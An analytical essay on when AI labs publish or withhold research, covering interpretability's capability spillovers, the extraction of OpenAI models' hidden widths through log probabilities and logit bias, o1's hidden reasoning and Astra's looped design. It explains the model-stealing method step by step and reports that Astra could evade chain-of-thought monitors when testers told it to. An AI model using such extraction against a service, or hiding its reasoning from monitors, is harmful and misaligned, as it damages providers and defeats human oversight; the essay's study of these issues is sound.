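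This line of research continued in 2026, when Lahoti, Li and colleagues presented the latest version, *Mamba-3*, at a leading machine-learning conference. They acknowledged that transformers perform well and focused on the cost of running them. Some companies have adopted hybrids to reduce that cost, including IBM in its Granite 4.0 models of October 2025. Cheaper models can still advance the field, because a developer can do more with the same chips, but only a small part of that saving is due to research on induction heads.

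### Should researchers publish this kind of work?

H3 worried some safety researchers when it appeared. In April 2023, two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, considered whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research at all. They described three ways in which it could speed up AI. It might produce an improvement directly, give engineers an idea for one, or provide tools that help them find and fix faults in their models faster. The only examples they knew of were two recent papers whose authors confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation. In both cases, the research gave engineers an idea for an improvement.

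Hobbhahn and Chan also saw strong reasons to publish. Making AI safe probably requires many people who can build on one another's work, and publication attracts criticism and recruits. If work might greatly improve capabilities, they recommended showing it to a small, trusted group first. They recommended publishing the rest widely. Basic insights that could change how people design or train models seemed the riskiest to them. They were much less worried about methods for detecting what a model represents, or about another example of a known type of circuit.

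By that standard, the induction-heads paper was a candidate for sharing only within the trusted circle, since it proposed an explanation for an important ability of almost every language model. Restricting it might have delayed a modest improvement to a minor family of models, but it would also have kept a basic result from the academics who later tested it. In hindsight, publishing looks like the right decision. Hobbhahn and Chan warned against drawing much reassurance from such cases, because a few findings probably account for most of the impact, and several harmless publications are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

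Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was more pessimistic about the long run. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to improving capabilities much. He thought that doing it in private would slow the field's growth, and that keeping direct capabilities research private was far more urgent. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would come across serious capability improvements first, and would need to start working in private before then.

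Soares wanted organisations to share interpretability findings freely within a network whose members promised not to use them to advance the frontier. Sharing findings with other organisations would do little to protect trade secrets, so his proposal addresses only the worry about speeding up the field. It would work only if members kept their promise even when breaking it was profitable.

H3 is consistent with Soares's view that the field was still far from dangerous insights, but it can't be used to test his prediction about what success would bring. One commenter on his post gave a reason to expect more cases like H3. As training models becomes more expensive, so does trial and error, and developers may turn to interpretability for ideas. Another commenter thought Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy, because tools for looking inside models improve when thousands of people use them.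 This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that everyone could use.

#### The argument from scale

The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, but took the risks of publishing more seriously because of them. Chan replied that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. He said researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none of those improvements had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew.

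He was appealing to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. Participants in the discussion named some exceptions, including attention itself and better ways of representing word order. Chan added that because so few improvements last, each case is weak evidence, and a single lasting improvement could have a very large effect.

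Chan was right about H3 as a complete model, which its successors soon replaced. But the short convolution survived several generations of designs, which makes it a better counterexample than anyone had in 2023. It may have lasted because it is so simple. Potts (2025) makes a similar point about the Bitter Lesson in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, where he says that an idea that comes from studying a model doesn't have to be elaborate or depend on human knowledge. His example is the work on word order, where researchers found the limits of an old method and replaced it with one that helped models handle much longer texts.

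### Other improvements from interpretability

Potts, who works at Stanford and co-authored the 2025 tests of Mamba, thinks critics overlook how often interpretability has already helped. He credits induction heads with better SSMs, naming H3 and Based. He also cites better methods for steering language models from the inside, and "register tokens", extra tokens that improved transformers used for images. Such claims can leave out a lot. H3 was a better SSM, but it still fell slightly short of a transformer.

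Even Potts wanted the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, and he was less satisfied with its contribution to safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the system prompt and, as far as the public knows, didn't need to identify a circuit.

A commenter on the H3 case study had made much the same complaint, that interpretability improves safety as rarely as it leads to lasting gains in capabilities. If that is right, the lack of harm so far is a poor argument for publishing future work, because the field may be too immature to have produced much harm or benefit. The public record may also miss some of the harm, since a company that used interpretability to train a better model would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

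## Measuring the hidden size of OpenAI's models from outside

A paper can also expose a company's secret while giving the field almost nothing to build with. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several OpenAI models by using them as a paying customer would. The width, which OpenAI kept secret for these models, is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. The researchers wanted to show that companies were revealing parts of their models through their own services. The first author, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, but has since left. Another author worked at OpenAI.

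### How scores reveal the width

A language model turns a text into an internal list of numbers. Its last layer converts that list into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The vocabulary is much larger than the list. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while the length of the list, called the model's width, ranged from 4,096 to 8,192. Because all the scores are computed from this shorter list, they can't vary independently of one another.

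The table below describes an imaginary model with a vocabulary of five words and a width of two. The second column holds the weights in its last layer. The other columns hold the scores for three texts, with the model's two internal numbers for each text in brackets.

| Word | Last-layer weights | Text A (2, 1) | Text B (1, 3) | Text C (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
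| sat | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| ran | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| mat | 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The score of "mat" for text A is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the scores, but can notice that column C equals column A plus twice column B in every row. The column for any further text would also be a mixture of A and B. Only two columns are independent, so the width is two. If the last layer worked from three numbers, the third column would normally not be a mixture of the first two. Mathematicians call the number of independent columns the rank of the matrix.

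Computers round their numbers, so with a real model the columns never match exactly. Carlini and colleagues looked for the point after which new columns added little except rounding error. They tested this on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757 because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

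The scores also reveal most of the information about the last layer's weights. They can't determine the weights exactly, because doubling the internal numbers and halving the weights would give the same scores.

### What the researchers measured and withheld

No company displayed all of its models' scores. OpenAI's interface for programmers returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. Both features had ordinary uses, but together they let an outsider work out the scores that OpenAI did not display.

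| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106 version) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The group measured only models it had advance permission to measure, all of them OpenAI's. Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness, but the paper gives no width for it. OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right.

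The researchers published the first three widths because OpenAI had retired those models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was still in use, and OpenAI asked them not to publish its width. They agreed and deleted the data they had collected.

Fear of speeding up the field doesn't explain this request very well. A current model's width is about as useless for building a stronger model as a retired model's, but it interests competitors more. OpenAI may also have been thinking of security, since the group had protected the weights of the three newer models by not trying to recover their last layer. A few employees of a competitor already knew the width. By the strict definition, the measurement was a proprietary disclosure, and OpenAI had allowed it.

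### Advance notice and the companies' changes

In a post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers explain that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They had a working version in November and notified the companies in December. They then waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security. Google changed its service after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, shortly before the paper came out.

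Both companies restricted the combined use of log probabilities and logit bias. OpenAI's customers soon noticed. In the developer forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one customer found that logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. This customer had been using the two features together for an unrelated purpose and asked for a workaround. Anthropic did not need to make this change because it had never offered logit bias.

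The delay mattered more here than an embargo usually does, because it gave the companies time to make the published technique much more expensive to use. Without it, readers could have measured current models for a few hundred dollars, which would have damaged trade secrets far more than publishing three old widths did.

### The same secret, found twice

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), three researchers at the University of Southern California, independently discovered the same weakness. In February 2024, before the 90 days had ended, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put the cost at under $1,000. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, appeared in the same month as the other group's.

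Their measurement gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two. Any faulty output looks like a new independent column and adds one to the measured width, so about 500 faulty outputs would have been enough to turn 4,096 into 4,600.

That guess is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two, so the true figure may have been nearer 4,600. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and a user in another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, gives the width of the largest GPT-3 model as 12,288. Finlayson and colleagues also measured a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than the ones in the table, and OpenAI may have changed the width in between.

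So OpenAI's request kept the exact hidden size from the public but not the approximate size, which would be enough for a competitor for most purposes. Withholding a number that others can estimate protects only the difference between their estimate and the confirmed figure, and here that difference was small. The change to the interface helped OpenAI more because it also covered models that nobody had measured yet.

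Carlini and colleagues instead concluded that if two groups could find the weakness at about the same time, attackers could find it too, so keeping quiet about the method would not have kept anyone safe for long. This seems a good argument for publishing the method, which companies needed to know to protect themselves, but a weaker one for publishing the width itself, which nobody needed for that purpose.

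### What a width is worth to a competitor

A wider model usually has more parameters, but the width alone doesn't determine how many. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, use a formula for the parameter count that, for a model with the proportions of Meta's Llama 3, comes to roughly:

parameters = 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width

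A model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 7.8 billion parameters if it had 32 layers and 14.8 billion if it had 64. A mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of parameters called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, could be much larger. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token, like most known models of that width, but said its total could be much higher.

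Recovering the last layer would not help a competitor much. At these sizes it would hold about 410 million numbers, around a twentieth of the 7.8 billion, and it can't produce text without the layers before it. Carlini's group saw no obvious way to extend the method to a second layer, because the calculations there are not simple mixtures. A competitor would still lack the training data, the human judgements used in RLHF and the details of how OpenAI trained the model.

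Finlayson and colleagues concluded that knowing the width would not help a competitor "boost performance of their own model". The claim is easy to believe, although they had an interest in making it because they were publishing an estimate. Meta had published the widths of its LLaMA models a year earlier, so engineers already had good examples to copy. The case closely resembles the leaked model size in the worked example at the start, which saved nobody any time.

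#### When the details add up

The case for secrecy is stronger if a competitor collects many such details. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that a model's size largely determines the computing power and memory needed to run it, and therefore its price and speed. Companies may hide the size so nobody can check their costs.

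If GPT-3.5 Turbo used 7 billion parameters per token, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, it would have needed about one twenty-fifth of the computation for each token. A competitor that knew this could tell that OpenAI's low prices came mainly from a smaller model, and would not expect OpenAI to raise them later to stop losing money. It could then set its own prices with more confidence.

Size also helps to explain performance. Nikolić notes that outsiders who don't know a model's size can't tell whether it is better because of new algorithms, better data or more parameters. Knowing which would help a competitor decide whether to spend its money on chips or on data. This is the most plausible way for a leaked size to advance the field. Evidence that a small model is good enough for a popular chatbot could persuade other developers to build small models too, much as a capability demonstration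 would. By 2024, though, they could already see from OpenAI's prices that its models had become cheap to run, so they would have learned little more from a model's width.

Outsiders have since learned other small details about how OpenAI builds its models in a similar way. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, could tell from a single response how precisely a model stores its scores. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

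### Whether the changes held

The changes made exact measurement much harder, but not immediately. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as letting outsiders derive individual scores by making extra queries. According to Ellis and colleagues, by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and reported a probability only for the token the model produced, so the 2024 methods no longer worked on them.

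Ellis and colleagues then showed that outsiders can still roughly estimate a model's size using only those single probabilities and the time the model takes to respond. They tested their method on 32 open models. Their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about 50%.

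The method needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the one from 2024, typically about 400 billion for one model. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. The researchers have not tried it on a commercial service, where shared hardware could make response times harder to interpret. For now, the companies have left outsiders with a rough and expensive measurement in place of an exact one that cost a few hundred dollars.

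But a competitor may not need any probabilities. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, on the theory that a model needs more parameters to remember more facts. Li compared the scores with those of 93 open models of known size. The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. After a critical post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li recalculated the figure in several ways and got estimates as low as 2.6 trillion. Commenting as bojieli, he conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper gives ranges that run from about a third of each estimate to about three times it.

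Nikolić, also using only text, tested how well models could continue passages from 37 famous works, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, since larger models generally memorize more of them. This gave minimum sizes for 21 models whose makers keep their sizes secret. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose width OpenAI had asked Carlini's group to withhold, the minimum was 9 billion parameters and the best estimate was 17 billion. The method can badly underestimate mixture-of-experts models, and a company could train its models to forget the passages. But no change to the reported probabilities would stop it, because it relies only on the answers that customers pay for.

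## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, o1 and Astra

In 2020 OpenAI published the full dimensions of GPT-3, including its width, which outsiders later had to measure for its successors. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't even give the number of parameters. In September 2024 it hid the reasoning that its o1 model writes before each answer, and in September 2026 it would not describe the design of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has cited both competition and safety in explaining what it withholds, but it has meant different things by safety.

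### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two sentences on how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then trained further with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

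OpenAI disclosed much more about GPT-4's results. The model scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also reported that this ability came mostly from the first stage of training and that RLHF hardly affected it, which is useful to anyone deciding which stage to spend money on.

Another result concerned prediction. OpenAI trained small models first and fitted a curve to their results:

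loss = *a* × *C*^(*b*) + *c*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But OpenAI didn't publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and its graphs show computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much computation GPT-4 used.

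Publishing in this way protects a secret without slowing the field. The missing number would mostly help competitors guess at OpenAI's costs. The published finding makes an enormous training run less risky for any company, because the company can estimate the result beforehand. OpenAI did have a safety reason for publishing it, since developers can prepare better for a model whose abilities they have predicted. Others had also published similar curves for earlier models, so the finding may not have changed many companies' plans.

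#### The system card

OpenAI attached a long safety document, the system card, which was far more open. It described risks ranging from disinformation to cyberattacks and printed examples of harmful answers that an early version of GPT-4 had given to outside experts.

OpenAI even explained the part of the training method that made the model safer. A copy of GPT-4 graded each answer against written criteria, such as whether the model had properly refused a dangerous request, and the grade counted towards the reward in RLHF. Other developers could copy this directly. OpenAI was evidently willing to give away a training technique when it mainly affected safety.

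The system card also discussed speeding up the field, which it called "acceleration risk". OpenAI had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce this effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had already held GPT-4 back for about six months after training it. OpenAI did not wait the additional six months. Both suggestions concerned the launch, so the discussion does little to explain why OpenAI kept the design secret.

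#### Sutskever's explanation

The day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the secrecy to James Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected it to become a more important reason, because it would eventually be easy to do great harm with such models.

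The harm Sutskever described is misuse. He came closer to the worry about speeding up the field when Vincent asked why OpenAI had become less open since its founding. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever answered, arguing that it makes no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI. That argument concerns future systems, and he had just given his main reason for withholding details of GPT-4.

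Sutskever also told Vincent that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason as the number of parameters. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits, a reason for secrecy unrelated to competitors or the pace of AI. Several companies were being sued for training on copyrighted work, and Sutskever did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

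Secrecy also made safety work harder for outsiders. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model learned from to predict where it will fail. He gave the example of a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, which people wouldn't trust. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI gave some academics access. Those academics could find failures but couldn't trace them to the training data.

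GPT-4's size and hardware were useless secrets, much like the model widths that outsiders later measured, and OpenAI later released some figures about its pretraining. The training method and data recipe raised both worries, since they would have helped anyone with enough computers. Sutskever's ranking and the publication of so many impressive results both suggest that competition was the deciding reason for the secrecy.

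### o1's hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives an example of such reasoning. A user asks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Users of o1 saw the answer and the model's own summary of its reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that programmers still had to pay for the hidden reasoning tokens.

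OpenAI said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It explained monitoring most fully. A developer can read a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning to manipulate someone, but only if the model writes freely. If customers could see the reasoning, OpenAI would want to train the model to keep it polite and within company policy. The model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly. OpenAI also did not want users to see reasoning that broke company policy, which sounds more like a worry about embarrassment or harmful content.

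OpenAI did not explain "competitive advantage". Willison took it to mean stopping other developers from training their models on o1's reasoning, and OpenAI has since confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that preventing such copying was a secondary reason for the design and that preserving monitoring had always been the bigger priority. As chief scientist, he was in a position to know, but he was writing two years later, when monitoring had become central to OpenAI's safety work.

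Other evidence suggests that OpenAI hid its models' reasoning at least partly to keep competitors from copying it. In a public question session in January 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, said that showing the whole chain of thought would lead to such copying, but that OpenAI was looking for a balance because people wanted to see more. That August the company released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, that showed their reasoning in full. It said it had not trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and advised programmers not to show it to their own users. So OpenAI could let outsiders see a model's reasoning without spoiling it for monitoring, at least when the readers were mostly programmers. The gpt-oss models were weaker than OpenAI's best, and competitors had less reason to copy them.

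Both reasons probably mattered. Monitoring explains why OpenAI hid the reasoning from the general public, but is a weaker explanation for hiding it from a business customer that asked for it.

### What a competitor learns by copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can send a competitor's model many questions and train its own model to reproduce the answers. If an answer contains only "3 and 7", the second model learns just that answer. If it also includes the failed attempt with 5 and 5, the second model is trained to predict each step and can learn to check its work on new problems.

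After building its own reasoning model, R1, DeepSeek measured the benefit of training another model on R1's reasoning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1, and the result solved 73% of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model directly with reinforcement learning, it solved 47%.

A competitor that copies the reasoning can't learn from it which problems OpenAI used in training, how OpenAI rewarded the answers or how much computation it needed. With only the text, the competitor can approach the performance of the model that wrote it, but will find it hard to do better. If the competitor knew the method, it could apply it to a stronger model.

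Distillation and published methods therefore raise different worries. Distillation shortens the lead because it helps only followers, while a published method can also help whoever is closest to the frontier. Hiding o1's reasoning mainly protected OpenAI's lead, and OpenAI also kept a useful method from the field by saying little about how it had trained o1.

Hiding o1's reasoning from users protected it only partly. To make up for what they couldn't see, OpenAI trained o1 to give answers that repeated useful ideas from the reasoning, and a competitor could collect those ideas.

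According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, the American government and American AI companies have since accused Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns to copy frontier models, including their reasoning. In 2026, news organisations reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information about how to detect distillation. Sharing makes sense because a customer that copies one company's model may well try another's, and the signs of copying don't reveal how any of the three trains its models. It protects their lead over everyone else but doesn't slow their own progress.

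### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. It published the weights and a paper on the training, and let users read all of the model's reasoning. R1 solved about 80% of the AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

To reward correct answers, DeepSeek had the model write a group of solutions to each problem and compared every solution with the rest of its group:

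advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 solutions out of 16 are correct and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In R1-Zero, an early version, this raised the AIME score from 16% to 71% without anyone showing the model an example of good reasoning.

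| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI gets its first convincing results with reasoning models | – |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI launches o1-preview | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek launches a preview of its reasoning model | 69 |
| December 5, 2024 | OpenAI launches the full o1 | 84 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its method | 130 |

Despite OpenAI's secrecy, DeepSeek matched o1's published results within about four months of the announcement. Google and Alibaba had also released models with visible reasoning before the end of 2024.

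It is harder to say whether the secrecy achieved anything. DeepSeek might have needed only two months if OpenAI had published everything, but there is no way to test this. DeepSeek had also described the group comparison in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so part of the work was already done when the 130 days began.

OpenAI's announcement may have helped DeepSeek, as capability demonstrations can. In it, OpenAI revealed that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its scores kept rising with more training and more time to think. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023, about a year and a half before R1. For most of that time, OpenAI kept both the results and the method secret. Hiding the results may have protected its lead better than hiding the method, but the dates can't prove that, because DeepSeek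 also needed time to build a strong enough model to start from.

OpenAI said at the time that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, meaning trained on their outputs. If so, some of R1's performance would be due to copying. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data included answers from OpenAI's models. Copying can't easily explain R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid o1's. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

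Twelve days after R1's release, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that the chief executive had criticized his company's lack of openness. Two years earlier, Sutskever had said almost the opposite, that OpenAI had been wrong to be open. Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that changing course wasn't a top priority. He also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead over competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open-source strategy and dwindling lead*.

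Publishing R1's method advanced the field far more than showing o1's reasoning would have, because any university or company could then use the method on its own models. OpenAI's silence about o1's training may have delayed this by up to four months, but only if the company would otherwise have published an equally useful account.

### Astra's design

Two days before OpenAI launched Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes it through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token.

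Raschka's example is a small public model, Nanbeige4.2-3B. It runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with about half the weights. The second pass takes as much computation as 22 new layers would, so the main saving is in memory. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka describes, found a smaller saving in training, about 7% to 18%. Its estimate is probably the better guide, because it compared models with about the same total size, memory needs and computation per token.

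Looping matters for safety because nobody can read the steps between one written token and the next. A model that runs out of layers before it has solved a problem must write down its intermediate results, which lets people follow the reasoning. If Nanbeige went through its layers 100 times instead of twice, it could take 2,200 steps before writing anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, published nine months before Astra's launch, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak (2025) named a shift towards such unwritten reasoning as one of four threats to monitoring.

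The depth of Astra's computation is a trade secret, but outsiders need to know it to judge whether they can trust the model's written reasoning. A company can't easily claim that keeping it secret hinders safety researchers little, though it could claim that about GPT-4's size.

#### What OpenAI has confirmed

Brockman declined to describe Astra's size and architecture, telling Stratechery that "we're not talking about the internal details". He did say that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credited "big bets" in several stages of training. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that when testers told Astra to try to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, it could.

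Pachocki was more specific on September 2, the day before the launch, when he wrote on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said changes in architecture weren't the reason.

His post doesn't confirm that Astra loops. Raschka thought it highly likely, but noted that OpenAI might instead have used up to twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm that Astra loops, but the words Kahn quotes from Pachocki don't mention looping. Two days after the launch, TNW (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it had deliberately reduced visibility to make the model more capable.

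*An Alien Mind*, which Pachocki published on September 6, gave three reasons why monitoring was weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing it out. The essay did not describe Astra's design. Recurrent depth could help a model solve problems without written reasoning, so outsiders can't check Pachocki's explanation without knowing more about the architecture.

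#### Who would benefit from knowing?

*Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a post in which Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, objected to the news reports. He would neither confirm nor deny them, but he argued that disclosing how developers train or run frontier models spreads advanced capabilities, and that only an extraordinary public interest should justify it. Achiam was speaking for himself, but he stated the worry about speeding up the field much more clearly than Sutskever did for GPT-4.

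The argument is weaker for this technique than for most. Researchers described looped transformers in 2018, and companies had released several small ones that anyone could study. The Information's report added that a leading developer apparently considered looping worthwhile in its best model. That can still encourage others, as the 2017 RLHF paper did by showing that a familiar idea was practical. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set.

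The case for disclosing Astra's design depends largely on how much looping contributes to its performance. Raschka suspected that better training and data explained most of it. If he is right, competitors would gain little from knowing the design, and the case for disclosure is strong. If looping is the main cause, Achiam's worry is more serious, but so is the danger that other developers will adopt the technique and loop many more times. Commercial pressure would encourage them to do so. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint described looping as a commercial edge that OpenAI had gained by sacrificing oversight.

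Pachocki's single comparison shows how useful a small disclosure can be. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the original report "very bad if true". After Pachocki's post, he said the design was less bad than he had assumed and seemed to involve only a minor increase in unwritten reasoning. Competitors couldn't have built anything from the comparison. They couldn't even work out the number of layers from it, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

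That also limits what it tells safety researchers, who have to take Pachocki's word for it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* suggests a way to make such disclosures more precise. The measure, from a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can perform without passing through something a person can read. For Nanbeige, that chain would be roughly 44 layers long, plus the steps inside each layer. A company could publish this figure without revealing how many different layers the model has or how often it repeats them.

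Measuring depth alone could still miss some hidden reasoning. A companion proposal from Redwood Research would also have companies report whether AI agents exchange information or store shared memories in a form that people can't read. Companies could also measure how much a new design improves a model when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning, compare that with how much the design improves the model overall, and have outsiders verify the result.

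## Anthropic's rule against publishing capabilities research

OpenAI gave competition as a reason for keeping GPT-4's design secret. Anthropic gives a different reason for not sharing how it makes its models more capable. In its 2023 post on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It did not mention protecting its business. A company that cared only about its lead could follow the same policy, so the stated reason is hard to check.

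### Three kinds of research

Anthropic sorts its research into three categories:

- *Capabilities* research aims to make AI better at any sort of task. Examples are more efficient language models, better reinforcement learning, image generation and game playing.
- *Alignment capabilities* research looks for new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic puts RLHF here.
- *Alignment science* checks whether those training methods work and studies what happens inside models. The discovery of induction heads belongs here.

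The rule covers only capabilities research. Anthropic publishes a lot of its other work but has not promised to publish all of it. An Anthropic researcher who answered readers' questions about the post said the company doesn't consider any research area entirely safe to publish. He said it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up the field, and formally reviews difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss the criteria in detail, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

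The review matters because the categories are based on the purpose of research, which can differ considerably from its effects. RLHF, an alignment technique, helped produce ChatGPT, and the designers of H3, a language model architecture, drew on interpretability research into induction heads. One reader suggested that Anthropic should also withhold the alignment research most likely to improve capabilities. Anthropic may already do this through its review, but the public would rarely find out.

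### The first Claude

Anthropic also said it tries to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it publishes nothing about the method. It trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

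Anthropic's decision not to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT is probably the best evidence that it meant what it said. Anthropic gave up a great deal of publicity and investment, whereas a company guarding only its secrets would have shown off its product. Anthropic was young and may not have been ready to serve millions of people, but it could have shown Claude to the press without serving anyone.

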